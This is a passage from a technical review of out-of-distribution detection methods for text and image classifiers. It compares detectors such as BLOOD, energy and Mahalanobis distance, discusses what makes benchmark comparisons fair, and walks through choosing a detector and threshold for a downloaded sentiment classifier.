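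It is unclear why BLOOD_L responds to Yelp at all. Jelenić and colleagues attribute it to the method's sensitivity to how texts are encoded. Review length is another possible cause, because a longer text gives the CLS token more words to draw on at each layer and could change the Jacobian regardless of the text's source. Scoring Yelp reviews cut to the length of an SST-2 sentence would help separate the two explanations.

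### Image classifiers

Jelenić and colleagues also compared BLOOD with the other data-free detectors on the ViT and the two ResNets. The ID data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the OOD data were photographs of house numbers and bean plants.

On the ViT, BLOOD_L had a mean AUROC of 94.4%, slightly below energy's 95.9%. BLOOD_L was the best detector in both tests with CIFAR-100, by less than a percentage point each time, and energy was the best in both tests with CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so this result fits the pattern on text, where BLOOD did relatively better on harder tasks.

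On the ResNets, where BLOOD_L was mostly at chance, BLOOD_M had a mean of 84.0%, the same as entropy and half a point above energy. BLOOD_M was the best detector in three of the four tests with CIFAR-100 and in none with CIFAR-10. Neither variant therefore clearly improved on the output scores for images, and a user would have to choose the variant to suit the architecture.

These image tests include no open-box methods, but other work has compared Mahalanobis distance with output scores. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports the share of NINCO's OOD images that each detector wrongly accepts, averaged over a range of pre-trained models. Mahalanobis distance accepted 46.5%, maximum probability 55.8% and maximum logit 63.5%. Results differed widely between models. On one version of the image Transformer BEiT v2, maximum logit accepted 28.7% and Mahalanobis distance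 47.5%. On a ViT pre-trained with CLIP, maximum logit accepted 68.5% and Mahalanobis distance 37.9%.

On convolutional networks, Mahalanobis distance can perform worse than maximum probability, the simplest score. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Gul and colleagues report a mean AUROC over five OOD datasets of 86.6% for Mahalanobis distance and 90.8% for maximum probability.

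## What makes a comparison between detectors fair?

A comparison can show which of two detectors uses the better method only if both had the same access to the model and the same data, including any data used to choose their settings. Results tables rarely show the data used for settings. A detector can gain an advantage from the training data its score requires, from tuning on OOD examples, from a choice made after seeing the results, or from default settings that were tuned earlier.

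### Training data beside no data

The easiest difference to spot between detectors is whether they need training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* ranks 21 detectors on each of its 56 image classifiers and averages the ranks. This single ranking mixes detectors that need no data, such as maximum probability, with detectors that need the ImageNet training images, such as Mahalanobis distance and GRAM, which checks statistics of the activations in many layers.

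A reader without those images can't just cross out the detectors that need them, because an average rank depends on which other detectors are in the comparison. Suppose detectors A and B need no images, and A ranks first and B second on two classifiers. On a third classifier, B ranks first and A fifth, with three detectors that need images between them. B has the better average rank, 1.67 against 2.33. Without those three detectors, A's average improves to 1.33, which is better than B's unchanged 1.67.

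Jelenić and colleagues put open-box methods in separate columns, so readers can ignore them without affecting the other results.

### Settings tuned on OOD examples

Tuning is harder to spot, because the formula for a score doesn't show how its settings were chosen. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and shifts each input slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident, so someone has to choose the temperature and the size of the shift. ReAct needs a cap on activations, and DICE needs a setting for what share of the classification head's weights to ignore, starting with the least important. Jelenić and colleagues list all three among the methods that use OOD validation data to choose their settings.

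Tuning practice varies, even for the same detector. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that ReAct's developers tuned it for ImageNet using images of random noise. Such images are easy to generate, but this tuning still requires ID images for comparison.

Detectors described as needing no OOD data may still be tuned on it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* defines its "sample-free" detectors as working without OOD samples during calibration, but it tuned any adjustable settings on a held-out set of both ID and OOD images.

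Tuning on OOD data is legitimate if the paper explains what the results mean. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) wanted to find the best performance possible for detectors that learn from data. They assumed access to validation data from the same ID and OOD distributions as the test data, and kept the settings that performed best on the test set. They call this a best-case analysis, so readers know the results are an upper limit.

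The open-box version of BLOOD is a similar case. Jelenić and colleagues fitted its layer weights on 5% of the test texts, which for TREC meant 25 questions and 25 news sentences. Where plain BLOOD_L still did better, the difference was tiny. Logistic regression, the simple classifier that sets the weights, can make use of a layer that ranks inputs the wrong way round by giving it a negative weight. A user without OOD examples can't know which layers those are.

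### Choosing after the results are in

A researcher can also give a detector an advantage by testing several variants and reporting the best one for each dataset. With RoBERTa, choosing the better BLOOD variant for each dataset would give a mean AUROC almost four points higher than BLOOD_L's.

Part of the gain from choosing the best of several variants can be luck. Suppose two variants both have a true AUROC of 80%, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The better of the two results will average 80 + 5/√π, or 82.8%. The best of 12 equally good layers would average about 88%. Errors for layers of the same model are not independent, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always upwards.

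Layers also differ in ways that a user can't see. For a classifier fine-tuned on SST-2, *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* reports that each layer's performance varied greatly with the OOD dataset. The paper uses the oracle's choice of layer only for comparison, which is fair.

Choosing a variant on one set of tests and keeping it for later ones is also fair. Jelenić and colleagues chose BLOOD_L after their main experiment and used only that variant in the tests on new topics and Yelp. They had also predicted that the upper layers would work better.

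### Defaults with a history

Begon and Geurts counted ODIN with its default settings as one of the few data-free detectors. Users can apply these defaults without any data, although data was needed to find them. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) used a temperature of 1,000 and a shift of 0.0014 in *Expecting The Unexpected*, and acknowledged that these values originally came from tuning ODIN to detect novel classes.

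Detectors were tested on five kinds of shift from ImageNet. The table compares ODIN's AUROC with that of maximum probability, which has no settings to tune.

| Kind of shift | ResNet-50, ODIN | ResNet-50, maximum probability | ViT, ODIN | ViT, maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel classes | 73.6% | 67.3% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Adversarial changes | 54.4% | 61.2% | 52.3% | 58.5% |
| Computer-generated images | 61.5% | 55.6% | 62.7% | 64.8% |
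| Corrupted images | 88.5% | 86.7% | 79.7% | 78.6% |
| Objects from several classes | 64.5% | 67.5% | 70.8% | 71.9% |

ODIN did better on novel classes, the kind of shift its defaults were chosen for, and worse on adversarial changes and images with several classes. This is only weak evidence that the defaults are specialised, because ODIN also did better on corrupted images.

A fixed setting can also put a detector at a disadvantage. Jelenić and colleagues set ASH to remove 90% of activations in every text classifier. ASH performed poorly at that setting, but another percentage might have worked better.

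### Tuning with held-out classes

Mondal and colleagues show that the choice of tuning data can change which image detector comes out best. They propose a method that tunes a detector using only the classifier's own training data:

1. Choose some classes at random and remove them from the training set.
2. Train a new copy of the classifier on the remaining classes. The removed classes are now OOD for this copy.
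3. Repeat with other random choices, and find the detector settings that give the highest average AUROC across the copies.
4. Try removing different numbers of classes, and keep the settings that do best on fresh samples of the simulated data.
5. Use these settings with the original classifier.

They compared this with tuning on random noise and on ID images with small adversarial changes. The table shows mean AUROC over six OOD datasets for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Like ReAct, VRA and PLF reshape the activations, but they have more settings.

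| Detector | Number of settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| ASH | 1 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.8% |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

Changing only the tuning data reverses the ranking of ASH and PLF. ASH beats PLF by more than 11 points when both are tuned on noise, but PLF leads by about two points when both are tuned on held-out classes. Detectors with more settings have more to gain from suitable tuning data, and can overfit more badly to unsuitable data. On ImageNet the gains were less consistent. Mondal and colleagues write that tuning on held-out classes gave PLF its best result on all five OOD datasets with a ResNet-50, but their table shows this for only three.

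They also compared the method with tuning on real OOD images and described the results as generally comparable. For PLF on ImageNet, tuning on held-out classes instead of real OOD images raised AUROC from 76.8% to 78.1% on near-OOD data but lowered it from 95.3% to 91.9% on far-OOD data. This is probably because the held-out classes come from the same dataset as the ID classes, so tuning on them prepares the detector better for near-OOD inputs.

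The method needs no OOD data, but it does need the whole training set and many extra copies of the classifier (50 for CIFAR-10 and 80 for CIFAR-100). The experiments cover only convolutional image networks, and Mondal and colleagues warn that Transformers would take more compute. The method can't tune a detector for a two-class sentiment classifier, because removing one class leaves only one to predict. It also simulates only unseen classes, so it doesn't tune the detector for a background shift such as Yelp.

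### One architecture, 56 ways of training

Even with equal access and careful tuning, a ranking of detectors may hold only for the classifier on which researchers measured it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* isolates the effect of training by using 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, such as different image alterations or training lengths.

The study attributes 34% of the variation in AUROC to the kind of OOD data and 21%, the next largest share, to the pairing of detector and classifier. The pairing mattered far more than the detector or the classifier alone. For example, suppose detector A has an AUROC of 90% on one classifier and 80% on another, while detector B has the reverse. Both detectors and both classifiers average 85%, so the pairing accounts for all the variation. When the study left out near-OOD images, which are hard for every detector,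 the share due to pairing rose to 33%.

Testing only on the classifier with the original ResNet-50 recipe, which researchers commonly use to develop detectors, would favour detectors that suit it unusually well. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all did best, or nearly so, on that classifier. SCALE, a relative of ASH that rescales activations, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely between classifiers. GRAM had an average rank of 6.54 and was more consistent, losing only 1.7 points on average relative to the original classifier.

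A classifier's accuracy does not reliably predict how well detectors will work on it. Across all 56 classifiers, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.04. It was 0.38 among classifiers less accurate than the original (76.2%) and −0.08 among the rest. Most of the less accurate classifiers had been trained to resist adversarial changes, which lowers accuracy and narrows the gaps between logits. Many of the more accurate ones were trained with strong regularisation, which makes the highest logits of ID and OOD images overlap more.

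The classifier's accuracy also affects some detectors more than others. The table shows mean AUROC separately for ID images that the classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong.

| Detector | Correctly classified ID images | Misclassified ID images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% |

For any one classifier, the overall AUROC is the average of these two figures, weighted by the shares of correct and incorrect classifications. If both figures stayed the same, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would add 0.1 × (90.7 − 67.7) = 2.3 points for maximum probability and nothing for GRAM. In practice, training that raises accuracy also changes the two figures, and can lower them enough to outweigh the gain from better accuracy.

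These are all image classifiers. The closest counterpart for text is Jelenić and colleagues' comparison of RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The two have similar architectures, and the researchers fine-tuned them with the same settings, so the models differ mainly in pre-training. BLOOD_L did better on average with ELECTRA, while energy and Mahalanobis distance did better with RoBERTa. Two models are a small sample, but for text too, different detectors seem to work better with different training.

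### The same classifier with different OOD texts

The choice of OOD texts can change how detectors rank even when the ID data stay the same. When Jelenić and colleagues tested 11 detectors on ELECTRA with SST-2 as the ID data, Mahalanobis distance ranked first with news sentences as the OOD texts and eighth with Yelp reviews.

A detector's score can vary widely across datasets and models. Over the roughly 180 pairs of text datasets in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, energy had a mean AUROC of 83%, with a standard deviation of 18 points across pairs and models. If the pairs were independent random draws, a mean over eight of them would have a standard error of 18/√8, or about 6 points. Testing two detectors on the same pairs removes some of this uncertainty, because a hard pair usually lowers both scores. But a lead of one or two points on a handful of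 datasets is weak evidence that a detector will do better on others.

### Should detectors with unequal access share a table?

Jelenić and colleagues object to mixed comparisons on practical grounds, but there is also a scientific reason to compare only detectors with the same access. Any real difference between two detectors with exactly the same resources must come from their methods. If one also has the training set, its lead could come from the data, and a good method for users without that data might look like a failure.

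However, comparing only detectors with equal access would not show how much a user loses by not having data. Someone buying a classifier may be able to ask the seller for the class means and covariance that Mahalanobis distance needs, and must decide whether to insist on them. The table gives the FPR95 of BLOOD_L, which needs no data, and of Mahalanobis distance in the same experiments.

| ID and OOD data | Model | BLOOD_L | Mahalanobis distance |
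|---|---|---|---|
| Patents and news sentences | RoBERTa | 46.8% | 11.3% |
| Patents and news sentences | ELECTRA | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| Known and new newsgroup topics | RoBERTa | 89.8% | 84.5% |
| Known and new newsgroup topics | ELECTRA | 91.1% | 93.4% |

The statistics are well worth asking for if a RoBERTa patent classifier might receive unrelated text, because using them would prevent about three quarters of the missed detections. They would make little difference for new newsgroup topics.

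Even this comparison doesn't isolate the value of data, because the two detectors also use different formulas. A cleaner test compares the same method with and without the data, and the gain then depends on the method. With RoBERTa, temperature scaling raised the mean AUROC of maximum probability by 4.5 points, while ReAct didn't raise that of energy.

Showing that one method is better than another requires giving both the same resources, and detectors in the same access class can still have different resources. To measure the value of data, a comparison has to include detectors from different classes. One table can serve both purposes if it groups the detectors by the data they use.

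### What to report

Readers can judge a comparison if the paper gives six facts about each detector. The hardest to report fully is the source of every setting, including the choice of layer and variant. If a setting is a default, the paper should name the data first used to tune it. The table gives the six facts for two detectors as Jelenić and colleagues used them.

| What to report | BLOOD_L | Mahalanobis distance |
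|---|---|---|
| Model access | Weights and architecture | Internal representations |
| Data access | None | Labelled training texts |
| Source of every setting | 50 random probes, fixed for all datasets; last transition, predicted in advance and confirmed in the main experiment | Class means and covariance from the training texts |
| Compute per input | One forward pass and 50 random probes | One forward pass and a distance to each class mean |
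| Kinds of shift | Unrelated news sentences, new topics, reviews from another source | The same |
| Random seeds | Five | Five |

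## How can a detector be set up for a third-party model?

Suppose a hotel chain wants to classify guests' messages as positive, neutral or negative. Its developers download a RoBERTa classifier from Hugging Face. They get the weights, a configuration file and a short model card that lists "customer reviews" as training data but doesn't link to them. Some incoming messages will be invoices, job applications or spam, which the developers want to send to a person.

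A team using a third-party model can compute a data-free score such as energy straight away. It is harder to decide how high the score must be before a message goes to a person.

### How much publishers document

A card of this length is typical. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models on Hugging Face have a card, with a median length of 238 words. Popular models have longer cards. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues found a median of 451 words for the most-downloaded tenth of 66,909 models and 234 words for the bottom 80%. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that nearly all of the 500 most-downloaded models have a card, but that the quality is highly uneven.

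Publishers identify the training data much less often. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 7.1% of 1.9 million models had a training dataset listed in their metadata, while 29.6% had a base model listed. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that the documentation of 97,940 models covered an average of 19.5% of the model-card items.

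The share of models with available training data is higher when models are weighted by downloads, but it has fallen. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 39.8% in 2025. These figures cover all kinds of models, including image generators.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) studies the 500 most-downloaded three-class sentiment classifiers and is the closest match to the hotel's situation. Four annotators checked every item on each model card. They found no information about the training data for nearly 68% of the models, and none about out-of-scope uses for 99%.

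Searching the whole model card can still help a developer identify the training data. One publisher named no dataset in the training-data section but named one in the general description. Kadasi and colleagues found that about 72% of the models whose training data they could identify used one of three public datasets. The official copy of one of these, a set of Amazon reviews, has since been taken down, but another copy exists. A developer who finds a likely dataset can check it by running the classifier on its training and test portions. Accuracy will usually be higher on the training portion if the model was trained on it.

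### What stays unknown

The hotel's developers find no dataset, so they can't say exactly what counts as ID. "Customer reviews" could mean long hotel reviews or one-line comments about phone cases. The labels may also be unclear. Kadasi and colleagues found that 23% of the sentiment classifiers had unexplained label names such as "Label0". The developers can work out which label is which by running a few obviously positive and negative sentences through the classifier.

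The developers can write their own definition instead, such as "a message in English from a guest about a stay". The detector then looks for messages outside the hotel's intended use. Some messages within that use may still differ from the classifier's training data, so the developers also need to check the classifier's accuracy. The sentiment classifiers had a mean F1 of 0.74 on their model cards, but 0.41 on 1,000 Reddit comments that Kadasi and colleagues had students label. An OOD detector won't solve the problem if the hotel's classifier does that badly on ordinary messages from guests.

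The training procedure is usually missing too, as it was for about 85% of the sentiment classifiers. The configuration file gives the architecture but not the random seed or, usually, the regularisation, and both can change which detector works best. The download may also be someone else's modified copy. Wu and colleagues classed 31.1% of the less-liked models as quantised, meaning their weights are stored with fewer bits. Published results for a detector on RoBERTa are therefore only a rough guide to how well it will work on this file.

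### OOD inputs that resemble the pre-training data

A classifier's encoder may have learned a lot about inputs unrelated to the classifier's task. In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) use the term PT-OOD for inputs that are OOD for the classifier but resemble its pre-training data. An encyclopedia article would be an example for a classifier built on BERT, which was pre-trained on books and Wikipedia.

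Miyai and colleagues trained a new classification head on image models pre-trained on ImageNet, leaving the encoders unchanged. They compared pre-training with class labels (supervised) and without them (self-supervised). The PT-OOD inputs were ImageNet test photographs of classes absent from the new task. The table gives results for small Vision Transformers with CIFAR-100 as ID data. The scene images in the third column are low-resolution and unlike the pre-training data.

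| Pre-training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Maximum probability, AUROC on scenes | Maximum probability, AUROC on PT-OOD | Nearest neighbours, AUROC on PT-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75.7% | 73.9% | 89.5% | 100% |
| iBOT (self-supervised) | 78.5% | 79.7% | 55.5% | 99.95% |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 76.5% | 78.2% | 56.6% | 100% |

The self-supervised models were slightly more accurate and better at detecting the scenes, but maximum probability was close to chance on PT-OOD. Energy didn't solve this problem, and with MoCo v2, a self-supervised convolutional network, energy had an AUROC of 34.9%, compared with 49.2% for maximum probability.

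Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how pre-training arranges the representations. Supervised pre-training groups images of the same class tightly, so the unwanted classes stay together, away from the ID classes. Self-supervised pre-training spreads them out, and some end up where the new head confidently assigns an ID class. A nearest-neighbour search does not use the head and measures only how close an input is to ID examples.

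The nearly perfect nearest-neighbour results may be partly due to image quality, since CIFAR images are enlarged from 32 × 32 pixels and ImageNet photographs are sharper. Image quality can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was also above 99.7% when the ID data was Food-101, a set of ordinary photographs of dishes.

BERT and RoBERTa also learn without class labels, so text classifiers could have the same weakness. But Miyai and colleagues tested only frozen encoders, whereas developers usually fine-tune the whole text encoder, which rearranges its representations. RoBERTa's pre-training text included many news articles, yet maximum probability had a mean AUROC of 78.5%, well above chance, on the news sentences used by Jelenić and colleagues. This suggests that full fine-tuning prevents the most severe form of the weakness.

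With newer base models, a user often can't tell which inputs are PT-OOD. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) checked the documentation of 27 open-weight language model releases. One release met the paper's standard for disclosing public datasets, and none met its standard for describing the mix of subject areas.

### Where to put the threshold

A data-free score ranks messages from most to least familiar, but doesn't indicate where to set the threshold. Begon and Geurts report that, for one image network, three quarters of the ID images had a combined score below −123.0 and three quarters of the OOD images had one above −120.6. A threshold of −122 would therefore work fairly well, but nobody could have derived it from the formula, and another network would need a different one.

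They recommend collecting inputs once the model is in use. If people can label some of these as ID or OOD, a few may be enough, because there is only one number to choose. The rarer OOD inputs are, the more inputs people must label to find any.

Without labels, Begon and Geurts think that an automatic threshold is possible only with assumptions about the OOD data. They give two examples:

- If the share of OOD inputs is roughly known, flag that share of the traffic, starting with the highest scores. If the hotel expects 5%, it flags 500 of 10,000 messages. If only 200 are really OOD, at least 300 of the flagged messages are ID.
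- If the OOD inputs are stable and score far above the ID inputs, split the scores into two groups with as little variation as possible inside each. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11 split between 3 and 9. The weakness is that this rule always finds a split. Given only ID messages with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, it flags half of them.

A small set of trusted ID examples gives a firmer basis for setting the threshold. Suppose the developers have 19 examples and set the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores. When a new ID message arrives, there are 20 scores, each equally likely to be the highest. The detector rejects the new message only if its score is the highest, so it accepts a new ID message with probability 19/20, or 95%.

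This is an average over all the sets of 19 examples that the developers might have drawn, and their own set could give a lower rate. The true acceptance rate is below 90% if all 19 examples fall among the 90% of ID messages with the lowest scores, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. More examples reduce this risk, as the table shows.

| ID examples | Threshold | Average acceptance of ID inputs | Chance that true acceptance is below 90% |
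|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 95% | 13.5% |
| 99 | 5th highest score | 95% | 2.5% |
| 199 | 10th highest score | 95% | 0.4% |

The 95% figure assumes that the examples and future ID inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. The last column also assumes independent draws. Choosing only clear, well-written messages as examples would break exchangeability. Their scores would probably be too low, so the detector would flag too many ordinary messages. A change in the traffic, such as a new booking system that adds a standard footer, would also break it.

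The threshold controls only false alarms, not the share of OOD messages that the detector catches. The developers need some OOD examples to measure that share.

### Four sources of substitute data

Hand-labelled traffic is the best source for a threshold. The developers draw messages at random, label each as ID or OOD by their written definition, and keep both groups. If 80% of the traffic is ID, they need to read about 24 messages to find 19 ID examples. While labelling, they can also record each message's sentiment to check the classifier. People will disagree about some messages. When Kadasi and colleagues had four students label the Reddit comments for sentiment, agreement was only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

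Unlabelled traffic is plentiful but may contain inputs that the detector should catch. If 10% of messages are OOD and all of them score above every ID message, a threshold that flags the top 5% of traffic misses half of the OOD messages.

Contamination also makes Mahalanobis distance less effective. Suppose ID messages have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in one direction, and 10% of the traffic consists of invoices centred on 10 with the same variance. Fitting to the mixture gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 10, which reduces the squared distance of a typical invoice in that direction from 100 to 9²/10 = 8.1. The total squared distance in the other 767 directions has a standard deviation of about 39 across ID messages, so 100 would stand out but 8.1 would not.

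A language model could write thousands of guests' messages from a short description, at little cost and without privacy problems. But a threshold set on these messages is reliable only if they are exchangeable with real ones, which nobody can confirm without real messages. Generated text may lack the typing errors, mixed languages and pasted email threads of a real inbox, and the detector would then flag real messages with those features as OOD. Synthetic text is more useful for testing the detector. The developers can generate invoices and job applications and check whether these tend to score higher than the real messages they have.

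The publisher could solve much of the problem by releasing the class means and covariance instead of the texts. A threshold would add only one number per score, such as the value below which 95% of held-out ID texts fall. The statistics must come from the same layer, text preparation and version of the weights that the hotel uses. They may be slightly off for a quantised copy. The threshold also reflects the publisher's data, so the hotel should still check it against its own messages.

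### When Mahalanobis distance becomes worthwhile

The 19 examples can set a threshold for the energy score, but they are far too few for Mahalanobis distance, which here needs more than 768 examples for its covariance matrix to have an inverse.

Even 1,000 examples give a poor estimate. If the data are normally distributed with d dimensions and a single mean, the n texts used for fitting have an average squared distance of exactly d. A new text from the same distribution has an expected squared distance of

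d (n + 1) / (n − d − 2)

For d = 768 and n = 1,000, this is about 3,340, more than four times the average for the fitted texts, so a threshold based on those texts would reject almost every new ID message. For n = 10,000, it is 832, only 8% above the average for the fitted texts. Whatever the sample size, the developers need separate examples for fitting and for setting the threshold.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. This ensures that the matrix can be inverted and reduces the influence of directions in which the examples barely vary. A nearest-neighbour score does not need a covariance matrix.

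Jelenić and colleagues always used thousands of training texts, so their results don't show how few would be enough. The developers can reasonably use up to a few hundred examples only to set the threshold, and switch to Mahalanobis distance once they have several thousand. If they have a number in between, they could try nearest neighbours or the adjusted covariance, and keep whichever does better than energy on labelled messages. Reading 5,000 messages at 20 seconds each takes about 28 hours, which is feasible for many companies.

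The benefit of collecting thousands of examples also depends on the expected OOD inputs. In the tests by Jelenić and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance outperformed energy by much more on unrelated news sentences than on new newsgroup topics. Collecting the examples is therefore worthwhile for detecting invoices and spam, but probably not for detecting messages that are only slightly off-topic.

### Using a public encoder

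The developers can also leave the classifier alone and compute representations with a separate public model. Barkley and colleagues take this approach with unlabelled ID texts. Besides Mahalanobis distance with a single mean, they test a new detector called ReSCOPED, which works as follows:

1. Run the ID texts through a frozen public model and average the token vectors of each text.
2. Train a small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, to remove random noise from these averages. In doing so it learns the direction s(z) in which the density of ID representations rises fastest from any point z, and how steeply.
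3. For each text, compute T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) measures how sharply the density curves around z. As in BLOOD, random vectors make this estimate affordable.
4. Record which values of T are common among ID texts, and give a high OOD score to texts with uncommon values.

For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/d. When d is large, nearly all samples have ‖z‖² close to d, and therefore T close to 1. A point twice as far from the centre as a typical sample has a T of 4. A point at the centre has a T of 0 and is also atypical, even though the density is highest there.

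The table gives AUROC for CLINC150 and for an SST benchmark that pairs film reviews with texts from other sources.

| Frozen public model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 81.5% | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 86.7% | 86.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
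| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 90.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

Mahalanobis distance is the sensible first choice, because ReSCOPED was clearly better only with BERT on CLINC150. Neither detector needs labels, but both need in-distribution texts with little contamination. ReSCOPED's noise level came from a test on two image datasets, SVHN and CelebA, and stayed fixed for all the text experiments.

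A fine-tuned encoder may still be better when labelled training data exist. Podolskiy and colleagues reached an AUROC of 98.4% on CLINC150 with Mahalanobis distance on a fine-tuned RoBERTa. But a public encoder requires no access to the classifier, so a customer of a remote service could use it too. It detects messages unlike the examples, whether or not the classifier would handle them well. Running a model with 4 billion parameters beside a much smaller classifier also requires considerably more computation.

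### Choosing by what is available

The table gives a starting point for each kind of access. Other data-free scores suit narrower cases. Comparison with the base model is for text generators, and ClaFR has little information to use when there are only a few classes.

| What the team has | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only, no examples | Energy if the service returns logits, otherwise entropy | Flag as many inputs as staff can check |
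| Outputs and a few ID examples | The same, or MixDiff if extra queries are affordable | Scores of separate ID examples |
| Outputs and thousands of ID examples | Mahalanobis distance on a public encoder | Scores of separate ID examples |
| Weights, no examples | Energy, or BLOOD_L for an ELECTRA model with more than two classes | Flag as many inputs as staff can check |
| Weights and up to a few hundred ID examples | The same data-free score | Scores of the ID examples |
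| Weights and thousands of ID examples | Mahalanobis distance | Scores of separate ID examples |
| Weights and the publisher's means and covariance | Mahalanobis distance | The publisher's value, checked on the team's own inputs |
| Weights and a public training set | Mahalanobis distance | Held-out ID texts, checked on the team's own inputs |

The hotel's developers write to the publisher and get no reply, so they start with the energy score. About 1,000 messages arrive each day and staff can check 50, so the developers flag the 5% with the highest scores. Over the next two weeks, they label 240 messages drawn at random. Suppose 199 are ID and 41 are OOD. They move the threshold to the 10th highest ID score, and 15 of the 41 OOD messages exceed it.

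The detector therefore catches about 37% of OOD messages, although with only 41 examples the true figure could easily be from 22% to 52%. At this rate it would flag roughly 100 messages a day, about 60 of them OOD. The staff can check only half of the flagged messages, so the hotel must find more staff time, accept more misses or improve the detector.

The developers can choose which improvement to try by looking at the 26 missed messages. If these are varied and clearly unrelated to hotel stays, collecting a few thousand ID messages for Mahalanobis distance is likely to help. If most are invoices in the same format, the developers could train a simple classifier to recognise them. Begon and Geurts had excellent results from a linear model that combined all their scores and was trained on OOD examples of the same kind as those in the test.
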